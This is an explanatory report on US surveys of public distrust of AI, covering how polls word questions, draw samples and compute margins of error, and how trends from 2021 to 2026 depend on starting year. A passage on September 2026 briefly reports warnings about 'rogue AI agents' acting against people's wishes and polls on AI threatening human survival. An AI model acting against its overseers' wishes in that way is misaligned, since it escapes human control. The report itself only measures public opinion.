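# Public distrust of AI: what surveys show about its trend, party differences and age differences

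## What surveys about AI ask, and how they are run

Artificial intelligence (AI) is technology that lets computers do things people normally do, such as recognising speech, writing text or making decisions. Researchers have surveyed the public about it for more than a decade. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. More than half of the surveys date from 2022 or 2023. Much of this work concerns the United States, where the usual summary is that people distrust AI and distrust it more each year.

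Polls show different trends in American attitudes to AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of adults expecting AI to do more harm than good in their own lives rose from 44% to 55% within a year. Yet the share who told Pew Research Center (2026), a non-partisan research organisation, that AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited was 52% in both 2023 and 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that attitudes improved for two years, up to 2025, and then worsened. A writer can therefore cite a reputable pollster to claim that distrust is soaring, that worry has been flat since 2023, or that attitudes improved until 2025. The starting year can also change the trend within a single series. Pew describes Americans as "increasingly wary of AI", which is true of its figures from 2021 onwards but not from 2023 onwards.

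Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen. The pollsters asked different questions of different samples, and chance moves every result a little.

### What the questions measure

Journalists use "distrust" for at least five different things. One is worry, the expectation that AI will do harm. The best-known American measure of worry is a Pew question that asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel (Pew Research Center, 2025). They can answer that they are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew varies the order of the first two options between respondents, so that neither gains from coming first, and always puts the middle option last. Because the question only compares the two feelings, it doesn't show how strong either one is. Someone who is slightly uneasy and not at all excited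 is counted in the same group as someone who lies awake worrying about AI. Quinnipiac avoids this problem by asking about excitement and concern separately, on four-step scales, so people can say they are both very excited and very concerned.

Survey questions that weigh AI's harm against its benefit measure what people predict more than how they feel. Quinnipiac University (2026) asks whether, in people's "day-to-day life", AI "will do more good than harm or do more harm than good", with no middle answer. Gallup, working with Bentley University, asks about AI's overall effect and lets people choose equal amounts of harm and good. Pew has also asked people to rate AI's benefits and risks for society separately, each from very high to very low. Someone who thinks AI will cure diseases and wreck elections can rate both as high in Pew's format, but has to weigh them against each other in the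 other two.

Favourability questions come from election polling. NBC News (2026) asked registered voters to rate their feelings, from very positive through neutral to very negative, toward a list that included politicians, the two main parties, the Pope, Iran and "AI, that is Artificial Intelligence". Pollsters usually subtract the negative share from the positive share to get a net score. This allows AI to be compared with the other names on the list, and Fortune (2026) reported where it ranked. But NBC's poll has only one reading for AI, from a few days around the start of March 2026, so it can show that AI is unpopular but not that it is becoming less popular. That would take a trend series, in which pollsters ask comparable samples the same question at different dates.

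The questions about the remaining two quantities do use the word trust, but in different senses. Quinnipiac asks about the accuracy of a product, specifically how much of the time people think they "can trust the information generated by AI", from almost all of the time to hardly ever. Bentley University, for its survey with Gallup, asks about the conduct of companies: "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Someone could think a chatbot's answers are excellent and still expect an employer to use it to cut staff. Trusting AI's information also differs from trusting AI with power. Pew has asked whether AI will ever reach a point where people would trust it to make important decisions for them.

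A figure for trust means little unless we know whom or what people were judging, and for what purpose. A YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist* asked Americans how much they trust "AI" without naming a task. Some respondents may have been thinking about the accuracy of a chatbot's answers, others about a self-driving car or the head of a technology company.

A long line of social science research treats distrust as separate from trust, although in ordinary speech it means a lack of trust. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as the willingness to rely on a system, with good expectations of its competence and intentions, even though it might let one down. It defines distrust as active suspicion, the expectation of unreliability, deception or harm. The study examined Reddit posts, which coders could mark as trust, distrust, both or neither.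 A single post could, for example, praise ChatGPT's fluency and also warn that it makes things up.

Most polls don't distinguish a lack of trust from distrust. They offer one scale, from a lot of trust to none, so someone who lacks trust because they have never used a chatbot gives the same low answer as someone who distrusts it because they think its makers are lying. A "don't know" option would identify some of the first group, but Dreksler and colleagues found one in only 11% of the questions in their database. Much of the data cited as evidence of public distrust therefore measures low trust or worry. Low trust is a weaker finding than distrust, because it may reflect only sensible caution about what a chatbot says.

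### Who answers

The strongest way to choose people for a poll is probability sampling, in which participants are picked at random and nearly everyone in the population could be picked. Quinnipiac has a computer dial random telephone numbers, and live interviewers talk to whoever answers. Pew Research Center keeps a probability panel, a standing group of people who take surveys repeatedly. It recruits them by drawing home addresses at random from across the country, according to its report *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Most members answer online and some by telephone. The telephone option matters for a survey about technology because people without internet access may well see AI differently.

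Opt-in samples are cheaper. People volunteer for online surveys, often for a small reward, and the pollster accepts them until the sample has the desired mix of people. For Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a market research company filled quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region. The researchers then adjusted the results to match the population on those traits and several more, including education and internet use. PBS's *Your guide to understanding polls* warns that participants in opt-in surveys select themselves and may not resemble everyone else. Some respondents also answer carelessly or fraudulently. Dreksler and colleagues cite work by Pew in which 4% to 7% of respondents from opt-in sources gave bogus answers, which tended to be positive. On a question about AI's benefits, such answers would make the public look friendlier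 to AI than it is.

Serious pollsters correct their samples by weighting the responses. If adults under 30 make up a tenth of the sample but a fifth of the population, the pollster counts each of their answers twice. This works well for traits the pollster has measured, but it doesn't correct for others, such as a liking for gadgets that led someone to join a survey website.

Polls also differ in whom they survey and how they define party groups. NBC polled registered voters, while Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac reported on all adults. NBC first asked people whether they thought of themselves as a Democrat, a Republican, an independent or something else, and then asked the independents which party they felt closer to. Many pollsters count independents who name a party, called "leaners", with that party. In NBC's March 2026 sample, 30% of voters called themselves Democrats and 31% Republicans;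 with leaners, each party had 42%, and only 12% of the sample remained strictly independent. Quinnipiac reports independents as a separate group. "Republicans" in one poll can thus include people who would be counted as independents in another, and this difference alone may widen or narrow the gap between the parties.

### How large a change has to be

The margin of error is the range within which chance in sampling alone would usually move a result. "Usually" means 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer, the margin is

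1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

It is widest when p is one half, and pollsters normally quote that widest value. For 1,000 people it comes to 3.1 percentage points.

Weighting increases the margin of error, because a sample in which some people count double and others count half holds less information than its size suggests. Statisticians call this increase in variance the design effect. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 members of a probability panel for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with a design effect of 1.67. The sample was therefore about as informative as a simple random sample of 790 (1,320 divided by 1.67), which raises the margin from 2.7 points to 3.5. Many published polls leave out this correction, according to Langer Research, a polling firm. NBC's stated margin of 3.1 points for 1,000 voters matches the simple formula, so it seems not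 to account for weighting. Quinnipiac interviewed more people, 1,397, but states a larger margin of 3.3 points because it includes the design effect. NBC's smaller stated margin therefore does not mean that its poll was more precise.

For the question of whether distrust is rising, however, the margin of a single poll is the wrong number. Franklin (2002), in *The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls*, points out that the margin for a change is a different quantity from the one virtually all polls report. Both polls contain chance error, and both errors end up in the difference. If the two samples are independent, with margins m₁ and m₂, the margin for the change is

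√(m₁² + m₂²)

Suppose one poll finds that 40% of people are worried about AI, with a margin of error of 3 points, and a later poll of different people finds 44%, with a margin of 4. The squares of the margins add up, so the margin for the change is √(9 + 16) = 5 points. The apparent rise of 4 points is therefore compatible with anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 9. Comparing the rise with only the first poll's margin of 3 would wrongly suggest that the polls had established an increase. Adding the two margins and requiring a change of 7 points would be too strict, because two independent polls seldom miss by their full margins in opposite directions at once.

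The margin of error for a change between two equally precise polls is about 1.4 times the margin of either poll. Pew's 2026 survey of 3,488 adults has a margin of 1.8 points, so a change of less than about 2.5 points between two such surveys could easily be chance. Net scores, which measure the gap between two answers in one poll, are even less precise. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error in election polls* explains that the margin for this gap is about twice the margin for either answer, because a respondent who moves out of one group tends to move into the other.

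Surveys can measure a change in opinion more precisely by asking the same people again. Annenberg ran its survey twice in 2026, in late winter and in summer, and 1,241 people answered both times. For the change in the share expecting AI's impact on the country to be negative, the margin of error was about 4.8 points when the researchers treated the two waves as separate samples, and about 3.7 when they tracked each person's answers. If the panel has too many pessimists, it has them in both waves, so most of that error cancels out when one wave's result is subtracted from the other's.

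Readers most often go wrong with subgroups, which have larger margins of error than the full sample. In Pew's illustration, a simple random sample of 1,067 has a margin of 3 points, but the 160 or so Hispanic respondents within it have a margin of 8. Annenberg's summer survey included 213 adults under 30. If the design effect for them was the same as for everyone else, the margin for that group is close to 9 points, and the margin for a change between two such groups is about 12. A ten-point change among young adults could therefore still be due to chance. A poll with thirty questions and a dozen subgroups also yields hundreds of comparisons, and at the usual standard about one in twenty will look significant when nothing has changed. Pew advises looking for a pattern across several polls and being patient with a surprising result.

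These calculations do not properly apply to opt-in samples because, as Langer Research notes, a margin of sampling error requires a probability sample. They also do not cover errors from question wording, which can be larger than any discussed so far.

### Who pays, and what nobody has paid for

Many kinds of organisations run or pay for these polls. Pew is a research centre, and universities run the Quinnipiac and Annenberg surveys. NBC News and *The Economist* commission polls partly to produce news stories. Gallup has studied attitudes to AI with Bentley University and, in research on Gen Z, with the Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures. Governments, consultancies, advocacy groups and technology companies also commission surveys, though according to Dreksler and colleagues, some firms and political pollsters generally keep their findings private.

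Sponsors can usually get the answer they want from a fair question by choosing its subject. Over its two waves, Annenberg asked what effect AI would have on thirteen areas of life. For medical research, people expecting a positive effect outnumbered those expecting a negative one by 41 percentage points. For personal privacy, those expecting a negative effect led by 63 points. A health technology firm and a privacy campaign could each publish the result of one of these questions and give opposite impressions of public opinion.

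Sponsors can also slant a poll by choosing which results to publish. Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a British government survey in which 28% of adults thought AI had more risks than benefits. A company could report that only 28% are pessimistic. A campaigner could report that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one, since 14% saw more benefits than risks. Both reports would be accurate, but they would leave out the largest group, the 43% who thought risks and benefits were equal. It is unclear how often sponsors of AI polls do this. The evidence that Dreksler and colleagues cite comes from medicine, where industry funding is associated with conclusions that favour the industry.

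Of the studies whose sampling they could classify, 43% used online samples with no quotas or adjustments, 39% used some quotas or adjustments, and only 18% used probability samples. About 92% of the public opinion surveys in the database come from academic papers, so these figures describe the typical journal article rather than the Pew, Gallup or Quinnipiac polls that make the news.

The shortage of surveys that repeat the same questions over time is the more serious complaint. Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-running American tracker of attitudes to AI, and they blame, among other things, funding that seldom lasts. This was a little harsh even in January 2025, since Pew had by then asked its concerned-or-excited question in four different years, though with different wording in the first. But that was one question in a general survey, while a German project called MeMo:KI asked a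 detailed set of questions about AI in monthly surveys of a thousand people between 2020 and 2024. American surveys have repeated their questions far less often. By the autumn of 2026, Pew had six readings on its main question, Gallup had four on harm and good, and Quinnipiac had two.

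## Whether Americans' worry about AI has risen

Americans' worry about AI rose steeply once, between December 2022 and August 2023. Whether surveys show a further rise since then depends on the pollster, and even more on the year the pollster started asking.

The longest series comes from Pew Research Center's concerned-or-excited question. In each survey a few people, never more than 2%, gave no answer.

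| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The "more concerned" group grew by 14 points in under eight months and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. During that rise, the group with mixed feelings shrank by 10 points and the "more excited" group by 5. These are net changes, so they don't show how many people moved directly from mixed feelings to concern. Some people probably moved from excitement into the mixed group while a larger number moved out of it.

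The jump could also have come from a modest shift in feeling across the country. In December 2022, nearly half of the public felt equally concerned and excited. Someone who felt that way would need to become only slightly more fearful, or slightly less hopeful, to answer differently a few months later.

The series is flat after August 2023. The rise from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026 could easily be chance, because the two surveys' margins of error, 1.6 and 1.8 points, combine to 2.4 points for the change. A small real rise over that year, of up to about 4 points, is also possible. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), most of the increase among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years of the series, while worry kept rising only among younger adults.

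The 2021 figure may not be fully comparable with later ones, because Pew worded the question differently that year. Respondents first read a definition: "Artificial intelligence computer programs are designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", with recognising speech or pictures as the examples. The question then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", while later surveys asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)". The examples sound fairly harmless, so the definition may have kept worry down, and part of the rise since 2021 may come from Pew dropping it.

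Pew's change to a shorter question wording probably had little effect on the results. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% under the old wording in November 2021 and 38% under the new wording in December 2022. The old wording could still have mattered if opinion of AI improved between the surveys by just enough to hide the effect, but that is unlikely. The evidence for a jump also doesn't depend on the 2021 survey, because Pew used the same wording in December 2022 and August 2023, and the share rose from 38% to 52%.

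Americans concerned about AI outnumbered those excited about it by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026, according to Roser (2026) in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. The rise is nearly as large when measured from December 2022, when the ratio was two and a half to one. It had already passed five to one by August 2023.

Several events could explain the jump. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, twelve days before Pew began the survey that found 38%, and millions of people tried it over the following months. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading AI companies, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. News coverage could also have changed opinion. The two surveys can't separate these effects, because one was taken before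 nearly all of these events and the other after them.

The series also begins only in November 2021, so the 37% recorded then may not have been the normal level of worry.

### Polls that began after the jump

Other pollsters started later, and their results look quite different from Pew's. Gallup and Bentley University found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023. That share fell to 31% in 2025 and rose back to 39% in 2026. In the 2026 survey, 52% said AI did equal amounts of harm and good, and 9% said it did more good than harm.

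An 8-point rise in a year is too large to be due to chance. Gallup interviewed 3,270 adults in May 2026, according to Roser, and the formula for a simple random sample of that size gives a margin of error of 1.7 points. If the 2025 sample was about as large, the margin of error for the change would be only about 3.4 points, even if weighting doubled the variance.

How much worry has risen is less clear, because the answer depends on the starting year. Opinion has worsened sharply since 2025, which is the comparison behind Gallup's headline that Americans have cooled toward AI, but it has only returned to where it was in 2023. A reader who sees only the comparison with 2025 will probably think worry has reached a new high.

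Gallup's and Pew's results also differ for the years in between. From 2023 to 2025, Gallup's "more harm" share fell by 9 points, while Pew's "more concerned" share went from 52% to 50%. This is probably because Gallup asks people to judge what AI does, while Pew asks how its growing use makes them feel. After two years in which chatbots became ordinary and no disaster followed, a person might well decide that AI wasn't doing much harm and still feel uneasy about its future. This explanation is a guess, since neither pollster put both questions to the same people in those years in a way that would test it.

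In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share expecting more good than harm fell 4 points, from 38% to 34%, while the share offering no opinion fell 7 points, from 18% to 11%. Part of the rise in worry may therefore have come from people forming an opinion rather than changing one. Among those who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose from 54% to 62%, an increase of 8 points instead of 11.

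Between the same two surveys, Americans became more likely to expect harm from AI but not noticeably more doubtful about its answers. In March 2026, 21% thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, and Quinnipiac describes the answers to this question as largely unchanged since April 2025.

Trust in AI in general fell between August 2025 and May 2026, at least among the people surveyed by the polling company Morning Consult. The share who "do not trust AI at all" rose from 27% to 36%, according to *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026). Over the same nine months, the share who felt positively about AI fell from 44% to 37% and the share who felt negatively rose from 27% to 37%, leaving opinion evenly split.

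These figures are hard to use because Morning Consult draws on opt-in panels and its question about trust doesn't name a task. Its results are much more favorable to AI than those of probability surveys, which suggests that its respondents differ from the general public. The report's heading that nearly two-thirds of Americans "distrust AI" also overstates the result, since that 63% includes the 27% who trust AI "a little" as well as the 36% who don't trust it at all.

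YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026), which also used opt-in samples, asked about AI's effects on society in two successive Aprils, though the second survey began on March 31. The share expecting negative effects went from 41% to 46%, and the share expecting positive effects went from 36% to 31%. YouGov gave a margin of error of 3.9 points for the first survey. If the second was equally precise, the margin of error for the change between surveys is 5.5 points, so both 5-point changes are within it.

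The table puts the series side by side, with more than one starting point where a pollster has asked often enough to allow it.

| Question | Starting point | Latest reading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (June 2026) | +14 |
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 52% (August 2023) | 52% (June 2026) | 0 |
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) | +2 |
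| Gallup: more harm than good | 40% (2023) | 39% (May 2026) | −1 |
| Gallup: more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) | +8 |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 53% (September 2026) | +9 |
| Morning Consult: do not trust AI at all | 27% (August 2025) | 36% (May 2026) | +9 |
| YouGov: negative effects on society | 41% (April 2025) | 46% (April 2026) | +5 |

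All three series in the lower part of the table start in 2025, the year Gallup recorded its low point. If Gallup's dip was real and not peculiar to its question, the other three pollsters may have started measuring at the bottom of it, and some of the rise they found may be a return to the worry of 2023. Their own figures can't show whether this happened, because they have no earlier readings on these questions. The 2025 and 2026 results show that several measures got worse within about a year, but not that Americans are more worried than they have ever been.

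### Expected job losses

The pollsters agree much more about jobs. In 2026, all four that have repeated a question about AI's effect on employment found more people expecting job losses than in their previous polls.

| Pollster and period asked about | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, next 20 years | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Gallup, next 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% (May 2026) |
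| Quinnipiac, no period stated | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| YouGov, no period stated | 53% (April 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

The starting year makes less difference here. Gallup's figure rose 6 points from 2025 and 4 points from the 75% it had found in earlier surveys. Levels differ between pollsters partly because they offer different answers. Pew lets people say they aren't sure, which 14% did in 2026, and 18% did so in YouGov's survey. Only 5% in Pew's survey and 7% in both Quinnipiac's and YouGov's expect AI to create jobs on balance.

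In April 2025, YouGov found that 53% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. By February 2026, the figure was 63%, with no significant change since September 2025, so most of the rise seems to have happened between April and September 2025. This timing is approximate because the figures come from separate surveys on an opt-in panel.

People can expect fewer jobs without feeling threatened themselves. Quinnipiac found that the share of employed adults who were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Still, 69% were unconcerned, at a time when 70% of all adults expected fewer job opportunities. In YouGov's polls, the share of employed respondents concerned about losing their job to AI, or having their hours or pay cut, barely changed, from 34% in 2025 to 36% in 2026.

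The prediction that AI will reduce jobs may even reflect a better opinion of the technology. Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026 Americans became less likely to think AI does worse than people at driving a car (by 7 points), giving financial advice (6) and giving medical advice (5). Mostly, they had come to think AI does these things about as well as people do. Someone who thinks so has a fairly good reason to expect fewer drivers and financial advisers. A pollster who counts that prediction as a negative view of AI is therefore including some people whose opinion of AI has improved.

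### Stronger worry among people already worried

Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of Americans who told Pew they expected AI to lead to job losses rose by 7 points, while the share more concerned than excited about AI went from 51% to 52%. Pew asked both questions of members of the same panel, so a difference between pollsters' samples can't explain why the trends differ.

One possible explanation is that Pew's concerned-or-excited question doesn't measure how worried people are. If the half of Americans who were already "more concerned" became much more worried after 2023, Pew's headline figure would not change.

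Some evidence from other pollsters fits this. In the YouGov surveys, "somewhat negative" expectations for society went from 24% to 22% between 2025 and 2026, while "very negative" ones rose from 17% to 24%. The rise in strong pessimism exceeds the margin of error for a change in shares of that size, which is about 4.5 points, but the rise in overall pessimism is within the margin of error. Opinion on regulation followed the same pattern. The share who wanted AI more regulated barely changed, from 73% to 75%, but the share who wanted it "much more regulated" rose from 38% to 48%. Laughlin reports that the share of Morning Consult's respondents who felt very negatively about AI rose from 12% to 18%.

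These are opt-in samples, so the margins are rough. A probability survey that measured the strength of worry every year would be better. Quinnipiac took a first measurement in March 2026, when 38% of adults were very concerned about AI and 42% somewhat concerned. Until pollsters repeat such a question, it's reasonable to read Pew's flat series as showing that the number of mainly worried Americans has stopped growing, though their worry may still be getting stronger.

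### How disliked AI is

In the NBC News poll of March 2026, 26% of registered voters felt positively about AI and 46% negatively, a net score of −20. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) reports that only the Democratic Party (−22) and Iran (−53) scored lower on NBC's list. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which carries out deportations, scored −18, the Republican Party −14 and President Donald Trump −12.

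The ranking is accurate but misleading about how many people dislike AI. More voters had a negative view of ICE (56%), Trump (53%), the Democratic Party (52%) and the Republican Party (51%) than of AI. AI's net score is low because so few voters like it. Some 28% were neutral or had no view, compared with 6% for Trump, so a good deal of opinion could still form in either direction. AI's exact rank is also uncertain. By the simple formula, a net score like AI's has a margin of error of about 5 points on 1,000 interviews, which is more than the gap between AI and ICE on one side or the Democratic Party on the other.

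Roser makes a stronger case about the level of opinion by comparing five probability surveys from 2026, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. Negative views outnumber positive ones in all five, even though their questions and answer options differ, which makes the agreement hard to dismiss. Roser deliberately left out opt-in polls. In one of those, by Morning Consult in May 2026, respondents were evenly divided, but the way its sample is drawn makes it weak evidence against five probability surveys.

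The surveys agree about the level of worry in 2026, but that doesn't show that worry is rising. Four of the five surveys in Roser's comparison took place between March and July. Only the Ipsos poll comes from the autumn, and a lot had happened by then.

### After June 2026

There was a run of alarming news about AI in September 2026. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a researcher quit Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a long essay urging American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it. Quinnipiac University introduced its September poll results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", or AI systems that act on their own against people's wishes.

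Pollsters responded quickly, and many asked whether AI threatened human survival. In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to Landymore. Of those polled, 17% thought this was "almost certain", and 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. About 48% thought AI was advanced enough that development should pause, and 26% thought industry leaders were issuing their warnings as a marketing stunt. Quinnipiac found that 38% of adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

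These numbers are remarkable, but they don't show a trend. Landymore's headline says Americans are "now terrified", but the poll behind it gives only one reading, and showing a change takes at least two. "Terrified" is also a strong description of people who chose the word "moderate". Quinnipiac's survival question was likewise a single reading. Without earlier readings, it is unclear whether far fewer Americans would have given these answers in June or about as many.

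Several other autumn polls also measured opinion only once. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in mid-September that pessimism outweighed optimism and that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. Roser reports that in the Ipsos poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post* on 9–13 October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

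The best available test is the one question Quinnipiac asked both before and after the summer. In March 2026, 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September, 53% did, and the share expecting more good stayed at 34%. If the September poll was about as precise as the March one, the margin of error for the change is 4.7 points, so the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. A large increase in this kind of worry between March and September looks unlikely.

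In late July, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports almost the same share from a later poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. But the comparison is weak evidence that opinion held steady, because different pollsters asked different samples, and there could have been a real change despite the similar figures.

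YouGov, however, did announce a rise, in the headline of *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), its article on a poll of 18–21 September for *The Economist*. The shares of Democrats, independents and Republicans who considered the risks of AI very serious average about 42%, so the national figure was roughly the same if the three groups were of similar size. If the headline refers to a rise since 2025, it mostly repeats what the older series had already found. Only a rise since the summer would be new. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* makes its comparison with 2023, so it can't show in which of the three years since then opinion moved.

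The September warnings could have affected opinion without changing Quinnipiac's result. The warnings concerned human survival, while the repeated question concerns daily life. Someone could be frightened by the news about the coming decades and still expect AI to go on helping with recipes and homework. Opinion could also have improved during the spring and then worsened in September, returning to where it began.

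If a later poll does find a rise, its timing alone won't identify the cause. Laughlin notes that Morning Consult's measure of trust in AI brands began to fall after October 2025, coinciding with headlines about layoffs attributed to AI, chatbots' effects on mental health and the spread of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). All three are plausible causes, but because they arrived together, the timing of the decline doesn't show which of them mattered, or whether any did. Angelo also lists opposition to data centres and higher electricity bills among the grievances. By September 2026, Americans had at least half a dozen possible reasons to worry about AI, most of which had been building for a year.

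Pollsters could get better evidence by interviewing the same people shortly before and after an event and asking what they had heard about it. If worry rose mainly among people who had followed the news, and their worry had not already been rising, the news would be a much more convincing explanation. But nobody knows in advance when a researcher will resign, so pollsters would have to ask about human survival every month to have a recent measurement from before the event.

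## How question wording changes the answer

Two polls taken within three months of each other in 2025 gave very different pictures of American opinion on AI. In late March and early April, Ipsos (2025) found that 42% of Americans agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", while 41% disagreed. In June, Pew Research Center found that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% were more excited than concerned. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far between the polls. The questions differ in several ways, and most of these differences can be examined separately using other survey results.

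### Feelings and judgements

Pew asked how people feel, while Ipsos asked them to weigh benefits against drawbacks. Ipsos also asked the same people about their feelings, in the same agree-or-disagree format and about the same products and services. In the United States, 64% agreed that these products made them nervous, and 38% agreed that the products made them excited. Nervousness led excitement by 26 points, while answers about benefits and drawbacks were evenly balanced, so asking for a feeling rather than a judgement makes a big difference.

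Much of the contrast between Pew and Ipsos therefore disappears when only their questions about feelings are compared. The two answers are also compatible, since a passenger may believe that driverless taxis save lives and still feel nervous riding in one. Dreksler and colleagues warn that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and they found that the vast majority of survey questions about AI are about what people think.

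The Ipsos questions also help to explain why Gallup's "more harm" figure fell between 2023 and 2025 while Pew's measure of worry stayed flat. Ipsos asked its American respondents both kinds of question in each of those years, and their judgements of AI improved while their feelings did not. The share seeing more benefits than drawbacks rose from 37% to 39% and then 42%, while the share who felt nervous went from 63% to 64% and stayed there. If Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 Americans a year, a 5-point rise is only just outside the margin of error. But the benefits figure had already risen from 35% in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), a yearly review from a Stanford University institute.

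Agree-or-disagree questions are prone to what pollsters call yea-saying, in which some respondents agree with whatever statement they see. Pew Research Center (2026) used yea-saying as one of three signs of poor data in a study of 11,114 people from opt-in sources. Yea-saying would raise both the 42% who agreed with Ipsos's favourable statement about benefits and the 64% who felt nervous, so it can't explain why the second figure is so much higher. Ipsos could measure the effect by asking half its sample whether they agree that AI has more drawbacks than benefits.

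### Products, daily life and society

The two pollsters also asked about different things. "Products and services using artificial intelligence" suggests something a person buys or uses. "The increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" could include an employer's software for sorting job applications, which applicants don't choose and may never see. The word "increased" also draws attention to growth, and some people may be content with the current amount of AI but not want more.

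Neither phrase is clear to everyone. Two-thirds of Americans told Ipsos they had a good understanding of what AI is, but only 44% said they knew which types of products and services use it, and 40% said they did not. Many respondents must therefore have judged the benefits of products and services that use AI without knowing which ones do.

No pollster seems to have tested these two phrases against each other. There is better evidence on a related difference, between AI's effect on oneself and its effect on society. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults about both in the same week of February 2026. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 23% expected a positive effect on their own lives and 31% a negative one, a gap of 8 points. For society, 16% expected a positive effect and 40% a negative one, a gap of 24 points.

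Answers also depend on the area of life named in the question. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that more Americans expected harm than good from AI in education and in their daily lives, but that they were divided about health care.

Ipsos found opinion evenly split on AI products, but opinion on AI's effect on society can be quite negative. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to weigh AI's benefits and drawbacks for society. More chose drawbacks (36%) than benefits (25%), while 20% thought them equal and 19% didn't know. Ipsos might well have found a similar negative balance if it had asked about society.

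### What the middle option does

Pew lets people say they are "equally concerned and excited", but Ipsos has no matching answer. Whether a pollster offers this option affects which headlines it can truthfully write. In June 2026, 52% told Pew they were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. Those figures support all of the following descriptions.

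| Description of the same answers | Share | How it is worked out |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 52% | as reported |
| At least as concerned as excited | 89% | 52 + 37 |
| At least as excited as concerned | 46% | 9 + 37 |
| More concerned, among people who took a side | 85% | 52 out of 61 |

The 89% and the 46% are both right, because the 37% in the middle belong to both groups.

The middle option makes excitement look rarer than it is, but it is very unlikely to explain the whole contrast with Ipsos. If Pew had removed the option in 2025, when 38% chose it, and all of those people had picked excitement instead, the result would have been 50% concerned and 48% excited, about as close as Ipsos's tie. Any less lopsided shift would have given concern a wider lead. An even split would have made it 69% to 29%.

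Two polls from spring 2026 give only a rough idea of how people in the middle would divide if they had to choose a side. Gallup, which offers a middle answer, found that 39% chose "more harm" and 9% chose "more good." Quinnipiac, which doesn't, found 55% and 34%, or 16 and 25 points higher. If Pew's middle group divided in the same 16-to-25 ratio, the 2026 result would be roughly 66% concerned and 32% excited, or two to one instead of nearly six to one.

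That is a rough guess, and it probably overstates how favorably people see AI, because only Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives, which people tend to be more hopeful about. But the comparison suggests that many people in the middle view AI favorably when a pollster makes them choose.

Others in the middle may have no view at all. The Pew Research Center (2026) question about concern and excitement has no "not sure" option, and only 1% left it unanswered. A question about jobs in the same survey did offer "not sure", and 14% chose it. On the first question, most people who didn't know must therefore have chosen an answer, and "equally" is the obvious choice. That answer groups them with people who have strong feelings in both directions. According to a summary of Ipsos's 2026 study on a Social Science Research Council website, the same people are often both excited and nervous.

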